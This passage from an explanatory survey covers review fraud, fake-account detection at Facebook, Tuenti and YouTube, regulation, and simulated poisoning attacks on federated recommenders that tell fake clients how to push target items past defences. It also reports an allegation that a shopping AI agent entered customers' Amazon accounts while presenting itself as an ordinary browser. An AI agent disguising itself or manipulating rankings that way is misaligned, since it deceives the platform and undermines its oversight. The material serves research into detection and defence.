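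Research assistants collected a sample of roughly 1,500 products from these groups between October 2019 and June 2020. Most were neither new nor badly rated. The average rating was 4.4 stars, half had at least 45 reviews, and sellers had started buying reviews for only 94 of the products in the first month on sale.

He and colleagues then followed the products on Amazon. New reviews per week nearly doubled, average ratings rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. Ratings started to fall after about two weeks. Once the sellers stopped recruiting, sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, which suggests many of the products were worse than their ratings had implied.

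Sellers often cut prices and bought advertisements while they were buying fake reviews, so the rise in sales could have had other causes. To isolate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used a short period in which Amazon deleted a very large number of reviews. Sellers who had bought fake reviews just before this period did not get the higher ratings but otherwise behaved like the other sellers who bought them. Comparing the two groups showed that the fake reviews themselves increased sales.

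Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on the products in the sample, compared with 23% on similar products whose sellers the researchers had not seen buying reviews. The median delay before deletion was 53 days, and most campaigns lasted less than a month, so they had usually ended by the time Amazon acted.

Every request the researchers saw was for positive reviews. Someone who attacks a competitor with fake one-star reviews has to pay full price for the competitor's product, and customers who are put off may buy from another seller instead. Nuke attacks appear in most simulations, but this evidence suggests they are much rarer than push attacks in this market.

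*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers still offering free products and commissions for reviews through Facebook. It also describes Canadian professional practices that have reportedly paid for reviews on Google Maps, and specialised websites that coordinate people or bots. Osborne argues that honest sellers may feel they have to buy reviews too, because they have no other way to respond.

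### Finding buyers through their reviewers

He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) had watched sellers recruit reviewers, so they had labels that didn't come from a platform's own filter, which most detection research lacks. In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, they used these labels to train a detector that looks for products instead of accounts.

The researchers linked two products whenever the same person had reviewed both. An ordinary product draws its reviewers from millions of possible customers, so it shares few of them with any other product. Products whose sellers recruit reviewers through Facebook draw on a much smaller pool, so they end up closely linked to one another. The researchers measured this with four numbers per product, including the clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs of a product's neighbours that are linked to each other.

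They trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest, using different kinds of information.

| Information used | Buyers detected | Other products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer network | 80% | 16% |
| Ratings, timing and other review data | 75% | 14% |
| Review text | 56% | 7% |
| Images | 34% | 21% |
| Everything | 83% | 12% |

The network was the best single source of evidence. It is hard for a seller to disguise because, although recruits can write more convincing reviews, the seller can't easily find thousands of recruits who have never worked for anyone else.

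Detection was easier in the test than it would be for Amazon, because about 43% of the test products had bought reviews, judging by the published rates. If only 50 of 1,000 products had bought reviews, the detector that used everything would catch 42 of them and wrongly flag 113 others. The researchers recommended that Amazon lower suspected products in its search results instead of banning them. A ban would be harsh on wrongly flagged sellers and would give dishonest sellers a reason to buy fake reviews for their competitors.

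They also tried the method without labels on about 65,000 home and kitchen products with 11 million reviews. An algorithm sorted the products into 20 groups, and two groups with only 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of the suspected buyers, which were the products the trained classifier had flagged. That classifier relied heavily on the same network features as the grouping, so the two methods would tend to agree even if both were wrong.

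*Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) uses only public data to detect campaigns. Its method recovered 92.2% of the reviewers whom the researchers had independently seen being recruited. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews it found, 87 belonged to products that had appeared in the Facebook groups. Applied to Amazon reviews from 2023, the method placed about one in eight five-star reviews from verified purchases within what looked like coordinated recruitment. Not all of these were necessarily fake, because genuine reviews can also appear during a campaign.

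### Real customers with real accounts

Sellers in the Facebook groups accepted only people in the United States who had an Amazon account and past reviews. Each recruit was one person with one account, so they don't fit the Sybil model, and even a perfect identity check would have let them all through. Phone verification, which the Cambridge prices cover, wouldn't stop them either.

Recruits would also be hard to catch with detectors that examine one profile at a time, because their other ratings may be genuine opinions about things they wanted to buy. He and colleagues point out that platforms tend to be most suspicious of new users with few reviews, while many of the fake reviews in the study's data came from experienced reviewers.

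Ikram and colleagues report that like farms combine fake accounts, accounts stolen from real people, and networks of users who are paid to like things. Osborne reports that specialised review websites also use both people and bots. Researchers don't know how much fake activity comes from people and how much from bots, and the split probably differs between a site where anyone can click "like" and a shop where a review requires a purchase.

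Some defences don't depend on who controls an account. The Influence Limiter would apply the same rules to a bribed customer and a bot, though a recruit with years of honest ratings would have built up a lot of influence to use on a few paid ones. Looking for shared targets also still works, because recruits who take many jobs create the kind of links between products that the Amazon detector found.

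### Whether bought ratings change recommendations

Sellers buy reviews mainly to raise the star rating and review count that shoppers see on a product's page. None of these market studies measured whether the reviews also change what a recommender shows to other people, but the reviews could do so in two ways.

The first is direct, because a recruit actually buys the product and the purchase enters the shop's records like any other. If the recommender learns from purchases, it links the product to the other things the recruit has bought. Those links would be weak for recruits' ordinary purchases and stronger for other products whose sellers recruit reviewers, so the product might mostly appear next to other products with fake reviews. A few extra purchases matter more for a product that sells 16 units a week than for a bestseller.

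The second works through genuine customers. Higher ratings bring in more of them, and fraud filters should not remove their purchases, because those purchases are real. A recommender that learns from star ratings would later be corrected by these customers' one-star reviews, but one that learns only from purchases would count every sale as a success, even when the customer was disappointed.

Amazon's search results showed a similar lasting effect. Products whose sellers bought reviews moved up in the results and mostly stayed there for at least two months after the sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, even though sales and ratings had fallen. Search ranking isn't collaborative filtering, so this shows only that one of Amazon's automated rankings responded to the campaigns and was slow to recover.

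Researchers could test the effect on recommendations by combining two of the designs above. Yang and colleagues' test relied on the lists of related items that product pages display publicly. Researchers could record those lists for products whose sellers recruit reviewers and for similar products whose sellers don't, then compare how often each group appears before, during and after a campaign. They wouldn't need to create fake visits, because the sellers are already running the campaigns.

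## How platforms detect fake accounts in practice

Outsiders can measure how much fake activity survives on a platform, but they can't see how the platform decides which accounts to act on. Several companies have described parts of that process. The most detailed descriptions date from 2012 to 2021, so they aren't a guide to current defences, and the companies kept their real thresholds secret. The descriptions are still useful because they cover detectors that ran on live services against real attackers, while most academic detectors have been tested only on simulated fake accounts.

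### What a platform knows about an account

Platforms check accounts in stages, and a ratings table lacks most of the signals they use.

| Stage | What the platform can check | What a ratings table holds |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Phone number, email address, device, network (IP) address | Nothing |
| Behaviour afterwards | Speed and timing of every action, messages, friend requests | Ratings, sometimes with dates |
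| Links between accounts | Shared devices and network addresses, friendships, shared targets | Shared targets |
| Response to a challenge | Whether the user passes a test, and how quickly | Nothing |

Facebook uses hand-written rules and machine learning to block fake accounts before someone finishes creating them or before they become active, according to MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook uses machine learning to detect fake accounts*. Other systems later look for the accounts that get through, which are harder to identify.

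No single registration signal is enough to identify a fake account. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, traced two million malicious accounts on Facebook and Instagram to about 1.2 million network addresses, some of which belonged to public access points that genuine people also used. Most of the accounts had email addresses from big providers such as Yahoo, Hotmail and Gmail. LinkedIn groups accounts that share such characteristics and then judges each group as a whole, as outlined in @Scale's *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016).

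Platforms can use other people's reactions to an active account as evidence of whether it is fake. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a Facebook system that examines whom a new user sends friend requests to and how those people respond. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine user, was above 0.9 even for users who had sent only a few requests. Facebook (2020) described another system, TIES, which learns from the sequence of an account's interactions over time. A ratings table doesn't contain comparable evidence, because films can't accept or reject ratings.

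### Spreading trust through friendships

SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, tested in 2011 on the Spanish social network Tuenti, assumes that fake accounts have few friendships with real people. It works in three steps:

1. Staff check a few accounts by hand and give each genuine one an equal share of trust.
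2. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. The process stops after a small number of rounds, roughly the logarithm of the number of users.
3. The system divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts. The lowest are the most suspicious.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cy and Dee are all friends with one another, and three fake accounts are all friends with one another. Dee has also accepted a friend request from one of the fakes. Ana starts with 20 units of trust.

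| Account | Friends | Trust after three rounds | Trust per friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Ben, Cy | 3 each | 4.4 each | 1.5 |
| Dee | 4 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| Fake that Dee befriended | 3 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Other two fakes | 2 each | 0.6 each | 0.3 |

Trust reaches the fakes only through Dee, so they have little after three rounds. If the rounds continued indefinitely, every account would end up with the same trust per friend, 1.0, and the ranking would be useless.

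The social network Tuenti had 11 million users and 14 reviewers, who relied on reports from other users. Only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake. SybilRank ranks accounts by how likely they are to be real. Judging by random samples, almost all of the 50,000 accounts it ranked lowest were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Checking those 200,000 would take about 570 hours, compared with 10,300 hours to find as many fakes from reports.

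Higher in the ranking, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50% and then 10%, because some fakes had made many real friends. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues estimated how many fakes SybilRank missed, but Tuenti's confidentiality rules kept them from publishing the figure. They excluded very recent accounts, since genuine new users have few friends too.

A later system at Tuenti, Íntegro, was designed to predict which real users would accept fake accounts as friends. Boshmaf (2016) reports that its precision was up to ten times that of SybilRank. SybilRank was already 90% right in part of its ranking, so the tenfold gain must come from harder cases or a later state of the network.

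Few shops or film sites have a friendship network to analyse. Even on Facebook, analysing friendships can miss accounts stolen from real people, because those accounts have real friends. SybilRank ranks accounts by how genuine their friendships make them look. Cao, Yang and colleagues ran it on accounts that another detector had caught and found some of them in the middle or near the top of the ranking.

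### Accounts that act in lockstep

Another kind of detector looks for lockstep behaviour, in which many accounts act on the same items within the same short periods. Facebook's first published system of this kind was CopyCatch (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013), designed to find fake Likes on Facebook Pages. It looks for at least $n$ users who all Liked the same $m$ Pages, with the Likes for each Page falling within a fixed time window.

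In a small example, the rule uses three accounts, three items and a two-day window. The table shows the day each account rated each item.

| Account | Item P | Item Q | Item R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake 1 | 3 | 40 | 71 |
| Fake 2 | 3 | 41 | 71 |
| Fake 3 | 4 | 40 | 72 |
| Ana | 3 | 12 | 95 |
| Ben | 20 | 41 | none |

The three fakes rated P on days 3 and 4, Q on days 40 and 41, and R on days 71 and 72, so they break the rule. Ana rated P around the same time as the fakes, and Ben did the same with Q, as genuine users sometimes will. Each item has its own time window, so the fakes don't escape detection by waiting a month between items.

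The full system allows some gaps and counts an account if it matches on most of the Pages. Checking every combination of users and Pages would take far too long, so CopyCatch starts from randomly chosen Likes, finds who else Liked the same Page at about the same time, and looks for what else those users have in common. It then repeatedly adjusts the set of Pages and the time windows to take in more suspicious users.

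Beutel and colleagues also calculated how much the rule restricts an attacker who uses as many accounts as possible on each Page in turn. With $N$ accounts and $M$ Pages, the number of Likes the attacker can place quickly is

$$(m-1)N + (n-1)M - (n-1)(m-1)$$

Their example uses limits of 20 accounts, five Pages and one week, which aren't Facebook's real settings. An attacker with 1,000 accounts and 100 Pages could quickly place 5,824 Likes instead of 100,000, with 1,000 on each of the first four Pages and 19 on each of the other 96. After that, each Page could gain fewer than 20 Likes a week.

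The rule doesn't stop a seller with only one product to promote. That seller never reaches the fifth Page, so all 1,000 accounts can Like its Page at once without breaking the rule. The formula also covers only this simple strategy. An attacker who mixed the accounts differently for each Page could place more Likes, and finding the maximum depends on solving a mathematical problem from 1951 that nobody had solved in general when Facebook published CopyCatch.

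Facebook staff investigated 22 groups that CopyCatch caught in February 2013, and all 22 had used deceitful methods. Only five consisted of fake accounts. The other 17 consisted of real people's accounts, which attackers had mostly exploited through malicious browser extensions. Rather than delete the accounts, which would have punished the victims, Facebook removed some of each account's Likes from the past month and blocked it from Liking Pages for the next month.

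### Lockstep in any kind of action

CopyCatch assumes that a user can act on each target only once. SynchroTrap, the 2014 system that Cao, Yang and colleagues built for Facebook and Instagram, also covers actions that people repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. Two actions by different accounts match if they involve the same target or network address and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matching actions divided by the total number of distinct actions, with each matching pair counted once. If two accounts each follow ten people in a week and eight of the follows match, there are 12 distinct actions and the similarity is 8 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.67.

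SynchroTrap then groups accounts by linking similar ones in chains, so two accounts can be in the same group because both resemble a third. It ignores groups of fewer than about 200 accounts, because Facebook's staff found that nearly all accounts in larger groups were malicious. The results below are for August 2013, and precision is based on samples that Facebook's security staff inspected.

| Action | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
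|---|---|---|---|
| Liking Pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

Facebook's other systems had missed at least 70% of the accounts SynchroTrap caught in each category, but nobody knows how many SynchroTrap itself missed. A campaign with 100 accounts falls below its minimum size, and in several of the MovieLens simulations 50 accounts or fewer were enough to promote a film.

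Cao, Yang and colleagues think attackers act together because it saves money. Rented machines cost more the longer they run, and buyers want their followers by a deadline. But the people Amazon sellers recruit buy and review products from home over several weeks, so hourly matching would probably miss them.

### From known fakes to their accomplices

Google's system for YouTube starts from accounts that other checks have already caught. Li, Martinez and colleagues (2015), in *In a World That Counts*, describe how the system, LEAS, finds accounts that behave like the known ones. It links two users whenever they have commented on the same video within the past 30 days, and the link is stronger the more videos they share. Starting from one known fake, called a seed, LEAS does the following:

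1. It collects the accounts around the seed, skipping any with more than 500 links, because few known spammers have that many.
2. It spreads a score outwards from the seed through the links for a few steps.
3. It ranks the accounts by score and keeps the group with the smallest share of links to accounts outside it.

LEAS resembles SybilRank in reverse, because it spreads suspicion from fake accounts instead of trust from genuine ones. On 3 August 2015, it found about 24,000 accounts from 955 seeds. It reached around 8,500 of them from more than one seed, and reviewers judged all 36 they sampled to be fake. It reached the other 15,500 from only one seed, and reviewers judged 98 of the 100 they sampled to be fake.

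The 98% figure applies only to tightly linked groups, because the reviewers drew all 100 accounts from them. Looser groups probably include more genuine people. The text of the comments alone would have been weak evidence, because most were phrases such as "nice" or "very cool", which real viewers also write.

Google usually removed a detected account's fake activity for that day and left the account open. It closed accounts only when it was very confident that they were repeat offenders. Removing the activity protects systems that learn from it, such as recommenders, and does less harm than closing the account to people who were wrongly flagged.

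YouTube also corrects view counts. *Fake views removal and popularity on YouTube* (Castaldo, Frasca and colleagues, 2024) followed a thousand French channels for a year and a half and found corrections on over 78% of their videos. Google had earlier said it expected its approach to affect no more than a "minuscule fraction" of videos (quoted in Cluley, *Google fights back against the fake YouTube view industry*). The two claims aren't directly comparable, since Google was describing one measure at an earlier date. But the French data suggests that YouTube routinely records fake or doubtful views, even on videos whose owners may never have bought any.

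### Features that attackers can't easily control

Attackers can change how their own accounts behave, and before 2021 they sometimes adapted to a new Facebook detector within hours. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector, DEC, that therefore judges an account mostly by the people, groups, devices and network addresses connected to it. An attacker can choose how many friend requests a fake account sends but not how many its friends send. DEC calculates over 20,000 such features for each account by summarising data about its neighbours and their neighbours.

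A model with that many features needs a lot of labelled examples, and labelling accounts carefully by hand is expensive, so Facebook trained its system in two stages. A neural network first learned from over 30 million accounts that user reports, simple rules or known attacks had marked as abusive, along with a much larger number that appeared to be benign. Between 90% and 95% of these labels were right. The network condensed the 20,000 features into 32 numbers, and a second model was trained on those numbers using 240,000 accounts that people had labelled by hand.

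Xu and colleagues tested DEC on accounts that had already passed Facebook's checks at registration and login.

| Model | Abusive accounts found at 95% precision |
|---|---|
| Account's own behaviour only | Never reached 95% precision |
| DEC, one training stage | 22% |
| DEC, two training stages | 50% |

The test contained equal numbers of abusive and genuine accounts. Facebook estimated that without DEC about 5.2% of its active accounts would be abusive. With that share and the same error rates, DEC would flag 25 genuine accounts for every 26 abusive ones, and precision would fall to about 51%. But precision stayed above 97% in production, so Facebook must have used a stricter threshold and caught fewer than half of the abusive accounts.

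In production, 3.8% of active accounts were abusive with DEC running, compared with an estimated 5.2% without it. This 27% reduction is a more realistic measure of what DEC added to the other defences than the 50% in the test. The estimate is based on people checking 20,000 random accounts a day, so it includes abusive accounts that no automatic system had flagged, but not those that also fooled the reviewers.

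DEC works poorly on accounts with little activity or few connections. Facebook argued that such accounts do little harm, which is reasonable on a social network, but on a shopping site a fake account might need to post only one review to help an attacker. DEC also can't show why it classified an account as fake. Facebook removed age, gender and country from DEC's inputs for fear of penalising genuine users who resemble typical fakes.

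### Fake clicks on Taobao

The systems above protect social networks, but researchers at Alibaba studied an attack on the recommender of the company's shopping site, Taobao. In a "Ride Item's Coattails" attack, groups of workers click on both a popular product and a poor one, so that the recommender treats the two as related and shows the poor product to people interested in the popular one. Yang and colleagues exploited the same weakness with fake co-visits on YouTube and eBay.

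In *Large-scale Fake Click Detection for E-commerce Recommendation Systems*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2021) designed a detector for fake clicks and found it fast and effective on real e-commerce data. Paid workers who click on the same pair of products create a dense block of links between accounts and items, as fake accounts do in academic tests. But because the workers are real people, a check for automated behaviour may miss them. Tests on stored data also don't show how much a detector reduces manipulation once attackers adapt to it.

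### What happens after a flag

Platforms often avoid deleting accounts they suspect are fake, because some belong to real people. Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* that on a service with billions of users, even a detector with 99% precision would flag hundreds of thousands of real people every day. Facebook therefore sends many suspected accounts a challenge, such as a picture puzzle (CAPTCHA), a request to confirm a phone number or an identity check. Real users can then recover their accounts, and the platform learns from how people respond.

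| Response | Effect on a wrongly flagged person | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Block or delete the account | Loses access and must appeal | The account is lost |
| Challenge | Spends a few minutes on a test | Which accounts look suspicious |
| Cancel the fake actions | Loses some ratings or Likes | Visible counts go down |
| Silently give ratings no weight | Has no effect on recommendations | Little, unless the attacker checks the results |

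Silently down-weighting suspected accounts leaves attackers unsure whether they have been detected, and it does the platform little harm when it is wrong about one person. However, that person can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Down-weighting could also remove people with unusual tastes from the data, since some detectors tend to mistake them for fakes.

Challenges such as CAPTCHAs don't stop determined attackers. Between 5% and 15% of the accounts SynchroTrap caught were caught again, some because the attacker or the account's real owner had passed the challenge. One person can solve many CAPTCHAs in a row, and AI systems can now solve some CAPTCHAs.

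Facebook tests a new challenge by comparing groups of accounts that saw different versions, but it is hard to tell which of the accounts that passed were real. Kozlov and colleagues built a model that classifies accounts as abusive, benign or not yet clear, based on their activity for a while after they pass. Its precision was over 70% for each class, which is too low for punishing anyone but good enough for comparing two challenges. The team also kept some users on older versions, and so noticed three cases in which attackers had adapted to a change.

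### What a count of removals shows

Platforms often publish how many fake accounts they have removed. PYMNTS's *New Facebook AI Doubles Detection Of Fake Accounts* reported that Facebook removed 3.2 billion between April and September 2019, more than double the number a year earlier, and that the company credited DEC for the increase. But according to VentureBeat's *Facebook's DEC AI framework took down hundreds of millions of fake accounts* (2019), DEC removed hundreds of millions over two years. The increase was more than 1.6 billion in six months, so DEC can have caused only a small part of it.

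The number of fake accounts a platform removes can rise because detection improves, because attackers try more often, or because the platform becomes stricter. Attackers who fail at registration try again, and each attempt may add to the total. In slides for their 2021 talk, Xu and colleagues said Facebook took down 1.3 billion accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration. Accounts removed that quickly have no time to affect a recommender.

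The share of active accounts that are abusive is more informative. According to the slides, it is about 5%. With more than two billion monthly users, that is over 100 million accounts that could still be rating and clicking. To judge the risk to recommendations, an operator would also need to know the share of ratings or clicks that come from fakes, because one fake account may click on a thousand items while another does nothing.

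### What regulators have required

Regulators can demand information that companies wouldn't choose to publish, but the cases so far have been more about the companies' duties than about how accurate their detectors are.

Google gave the UK's Competition and Markets Authority formal undertakings on fake reviews in January 2025, and Amazon did so in June 2025. Google agreed to put warnings on the profiles of businesses that boost their ratings with fake reviews, and to delete the reviews of people who repeatedly post them. Amazon's undertakings also cover sellers who attach good reviews of one product to a different product.

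In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 prohibits businesses from buying or selling fake reviews, as well as fake followers and views from bots or stolen accounts. The rule allows fines on the buyers.

The European Commission's case against TikTok deals most directly with recommender manipulation. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election after intelligence documents described a coordinated campaign for one candidate on TikTok. Later that month the Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether TikTok did enough about the risk that coordinated or automated accounts would exploit its recommender. Opening proceedings doesn't mean the Commission has found a breach.

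### Software that acts for real customers

Many detection rules treat automation as a sign of fraud, but this is becoming less reliable because people now use software agents to browse, compare prices and buy things. An agent can open dozens of product pages in a minute, at regular intervals, from a data centre. SynchroTrap's designers traced some malicious activity to Amazon's cloud service in 2013, and a genuine customer's agent might run there today.

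Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' accounts while presenting itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer should have the same permissions as the customer. If agents identified themselves, a shop could separate their activity from human browsing, but it could also block them, so their makers have a reason not to identify them.

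The older definitions of fake activity may work better for agents than the detection rules do. Facebook's definition of an ill-gotten Like and YouTube's policy on subscriptions both depended on whether a person had a genuine interest. By that standard, a purchase that an agent makes at its owner's request is genuine. The 40 product pages the agent opened first are harder to classify, because they may reflect how it searches more than what its owner likes. A recommender that learns from page views would link those products as if a person had chosen to look at them all. A platform could reduce this problem by learning from purchases and ignoring the views, without deciding whether the account is fake.

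### Proving that an account belongs to one person

Proof-of-personhood schemes issue each person one credential, and a service accepts one account per credential. The schemes differ in how they check that a person hasn't registered before.

| Scheme | How it works | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonym parties | People attend events held at the same time and each receive one anonymous token | Travel, inconvenient times, and trust in the organisers of every other event |
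| Vouching | Members confirm that they know one another | Someone can present different identities to separate circles of friends |
| Idena | Everyone solves puzzles made by people, within the same two-minute period | Inconvenience, and AI may learn to solve the puzzles |
| World ID | A device called the Orb scans a person's iris and checks that nobody has registered that iris before | Privacy, access to the device, and false matches |

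Pseudonym parties and Idena test all identities at the same time, as Douceur's condition requires, because a person can't be in two places or solve two sets of puzzles at once.

World ID turns an iris scan into a code and compares it with a registry. People can later prove to a website that they are registered through a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the underlying information. This is meant to prevent websites from connecting a person's visits to their biometric data. People still have to trust the device that takes the scan, and they can't replace their irises if something goes wrong, as they could a password. Critics also worry that strong identity checks will exclude people who lack documents, live far from a scanner or are unwilling to give up biometric data.

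False matches become more common as a registry grows, because each newcomer is compared with everyone already in it. If the chance of wrongly matching two people is one in a billion, about 1% of newcomers would be wrongly matched in a registry of ten million people, and about 63% in a registry of a billion. A worldwide scheme therefore needs far more accurate comparisons than a phone that only has to recognise its owner.

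For a recommender, such a credential would sharply raise the price of a thousand fake accounts, which now cost very little. Like any identity check, it would not stop real customers whom sellers pay for reviews. People might also rent out their credentials, and the service could not tell from the credential who was using it.

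## What fake participants can see and change in federated training

The platforms in the last section collect every click and rating on their own servers, where their detectors can examine them. In federated training, this data stays on each user's device, which trains part of the recommender and sends the server only the resulting changes to the model. This protects privacy, but the server has no record of behaviour to check those changes against.

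Ammad-ud-din and colleagues proposed federated collaborative filtering in 2019, and most later systems follow their design. Google researchers reported in 2021 that they had deployed a version in a mobile keyboard app. As of December 2026, no large shop or streaming service has said publicly that it trains its main recommender this way. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) says that a lack of research on practical settings severely limits deployment. All the attacks below are simulations on public datasets.

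### One round of training

The recommender is usually a factorisation model or a neural network built on embeddings. Each device keeps its own user's embedding, and the server keeps the embeddings of the items. Yuan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Federated Recommender Systems*, describe the standard round:

1. The server picks a random group of clients and sends them the current item embeddings, along with the weights of any neural network.
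2. Each client combines these with its private user embedding, compares the predictions with what its user has actually chosen, and works out which changes would improve the fit.
3. The client changes its user embedding on the device and uploads only the changes to the item embeddings and weights.
4. The server adds up the uploads, applies the total to the model and starts the next round.

If a client uploaded changes only for the items its user had chosen, it would reveal those choices. In the version that *FedRecAttack* (Rong, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses, each client therefore includes an equal number of random items that its user hasn't chosen, treats them as dislikes, and adds noise to the changes it uploads. The server can see which items an upload covers but not which of them the user chose.

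The one-number model from earlier shows what a fake client can do. T's embedding starts at −2, which gives Ana a score of 1.0 for the film. Suppose each client whose user has rated T uploads a tenth of the gap between that rating and the prediction. Ben and Cy both gave T a 1, which matches the prediction, so their clients upload zero.

Now one fake client joins, with an embedding of 1, like the three genuine users. If it trains normally on a rating of 5, it uploads 0.4 in its first round and less after that, as Ben's and Cy's devices start uploading changes in the opposite direction. T's embedding settles at −0.67, the average of −2, −2 and 2, as in central training. But the fake client doesn't have to train normally. It can upload 4, which moves T's embedding to 2 in a single round. Ben's and Cy's devices then upload −0.4 each, and the fake client can upload 0.8 to cancel them.

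| What the fake client uploads | T's embedding | Ana's score for T |
|---|---|---|
| Honest training on a rating of 5 | −0.67 | 2.3 |
| Any number it likes | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Any number up to 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

In the last row, the server clips uploads, scaling down any larger than 0.5. One fake can then raise T's embedding only until Ben's and Cy's opposing uploads add up to 0.5. Two fakes could again hold Ana's score at 5.0.

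### What the attacker loses and gains

Compared with central training, the attacker loses most of the data about other people and gains a view of the model.

| | Central training | Federated training |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine users' ratings | Often public on review sites, hidden for clicks and purchases | On users' devices, except for any that users publish |
| Average ratings | Often on display | The server has no ratings to average |
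| Item embeddings | Hidden | Sent to every client in each round it joins |
| How embeddings change | Hidden | Visible to a client that joins more than one round |
| Other users' embeddings | Hidden | Hidden |
| What a fake account submits | Ratings or clicks in the normal format | Any numbers the server accepts |
| When a fake account has influence | Whenever the service retrains on its data | Only in rounds for which the server picks it |

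A service that moves to federated training could still publish some data about which items are popular. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *PipAttack* that music apps display their most popular tracks and eBay shows how many of each product it has sold, without naming the buyers.

Seeing the model lets an attacker test ideas without waiting for a live service to update its recommendation lists. Using the item embeddings, the attacker can invent a user, calculate what that user would be recommended and see where T ranks.

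### Recognising popular items from their embeddings

Several attacks make the target item's embedding resemble a popular item's, since recommenders give popular items high scores for most people. An attacker can often identify the popular items from the embeddings alone.

One clue to an item's popularity is how much its embedding changes between rounds. If the server picks a tenth of the clients each time, a film with 300 raters gets updates from about 30 of them, while a film with three raters usually gets none. The popular film's embedding therefore moves further in each round and takes longer to settle. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations*, tested this on the smaller MovieLens dataset. In rounds 4 and 8, a few unpopular films were among the 50 whose embeddings had changed most, but by round 20 nearly all of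 the 50 were popular. Their attack, PIECK, needs to observe only two of these changes between rounds.

An item's embedding also indicates its popularity. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that item embeddings separate into clusters by popularity as training proceeds. A simple classifier given only an item's embedding could tell whether the item's popularity was high, medium or low, with an F1 above 0.8.

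Yuan and colleagues found a third route. They invented users who had chosen items at random, calculated recommendations for them, and compared the ten items that came up most often with the ten that real users saw most. Nine of the ten items matched on film data (a similarity of 0.82), and all ten matched on Amazon music data. An item that ranks highly for invented users is therefore likely to rank highly for real ones.

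PIECK also uses popular items as substitutes for the user embeddings that the attacker can't see. Training pulls an item's embedding towards the embeddings of the users who chose it, so an item that a large share of users chose ends up close to the typical user. In the MovieLens test, 98% of users had chosen at least one of the ten films that PIECK picked out.

### What limits a fake client

Clipping reduces the size of an upload but not its direction, so it mostly raises the number of fakes an attacker needs. Random selection limits how often each fake can act. If a service has six fakes and picks a tenth of all clients each round, more than half of the rounds include no fake, and genuine clients can undo some of the damage in those rounds. An operator can also reject clients that change implausibly many items. Rong, Ye and colleagues allowed each fake to change at most 60, roughly what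 an ordinary user's device would upload, and found that varying that limit between 20 and 100 made almost no difference.

Genuine clients resist mainly by sending updates of their own for the target. Zhang, Li and colleagues give a formula for the share of the target's updates that come from fakes:

$$\frac{f}{(1-f)\,p + f}$$

Here $f$ is the share of clients that are fake and $p$ is the share of genuine clients whose update covers the target. For an item that almost nobody has chosen, $p$ comes almost entirely from the random items that clients add to hide their choices. The average user in MovieLens-1M, a table of a million ratings, has rated 166 of 3,706 films. If the device adds 166 of the remaining films at random, the chance that they include T is about 4.7%. The same calculation gives about 0.6% for research data from the games platform Steam, where the average user has 31 of 5,134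 games.

| Fake clients | Fakes' share of T's updates, MovieLens-1M | Fakes' share of T's updates, Steam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 14% |
| 1% | 18% | 62% |
| 5% | 53% | 90% |

Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that fake updates commonly outnumber genuine ones for an unpopular target, which undermines defences that assume most updates are honest. By their formula, whether this happens depends on the data and the size of the attack. Six fakes among the 6,040 users of MovieLens-1M would send only about 2% of T's updates, so the attack would have to rely on the size or aim of those updates.

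### Attacks that promote an item

Papers on federated attacks usually report an "exposure ratio", which is the hit ratio among users who haven't already interacted with the target. The early attacks needed some outside information.

PipAttack was the first attack designed to promote items in federated recommenders. The attacker needs to know roughly how popular each item is. The fake clients upload model updates that raise the target item's predicted scores for those clients and move its embedding into the cluster of popular items, while staying close to what genuine clients would upload. On MovieLens-1M, when the attacker controlled 10% of clients, the least popular film reached every user's top five.

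*FedRecAttack* instead estimates people's private embeddings from the few interactions they make public, such as likes and comments. It needed only 1% of all interactions to be public, but with none public it put the targets in nobody's recommendations on any of the three datasets. On the smaller MovieLens table, the targets appeared in the top fives of 0.4% of users with 2% fakes, 69% with 3% and 94% with 5%. Clipping probably explains the jump, since the combined push of a few fakes may be too weak to overcome the genuine clients' resistance, as with one fake against Ben and Cy.

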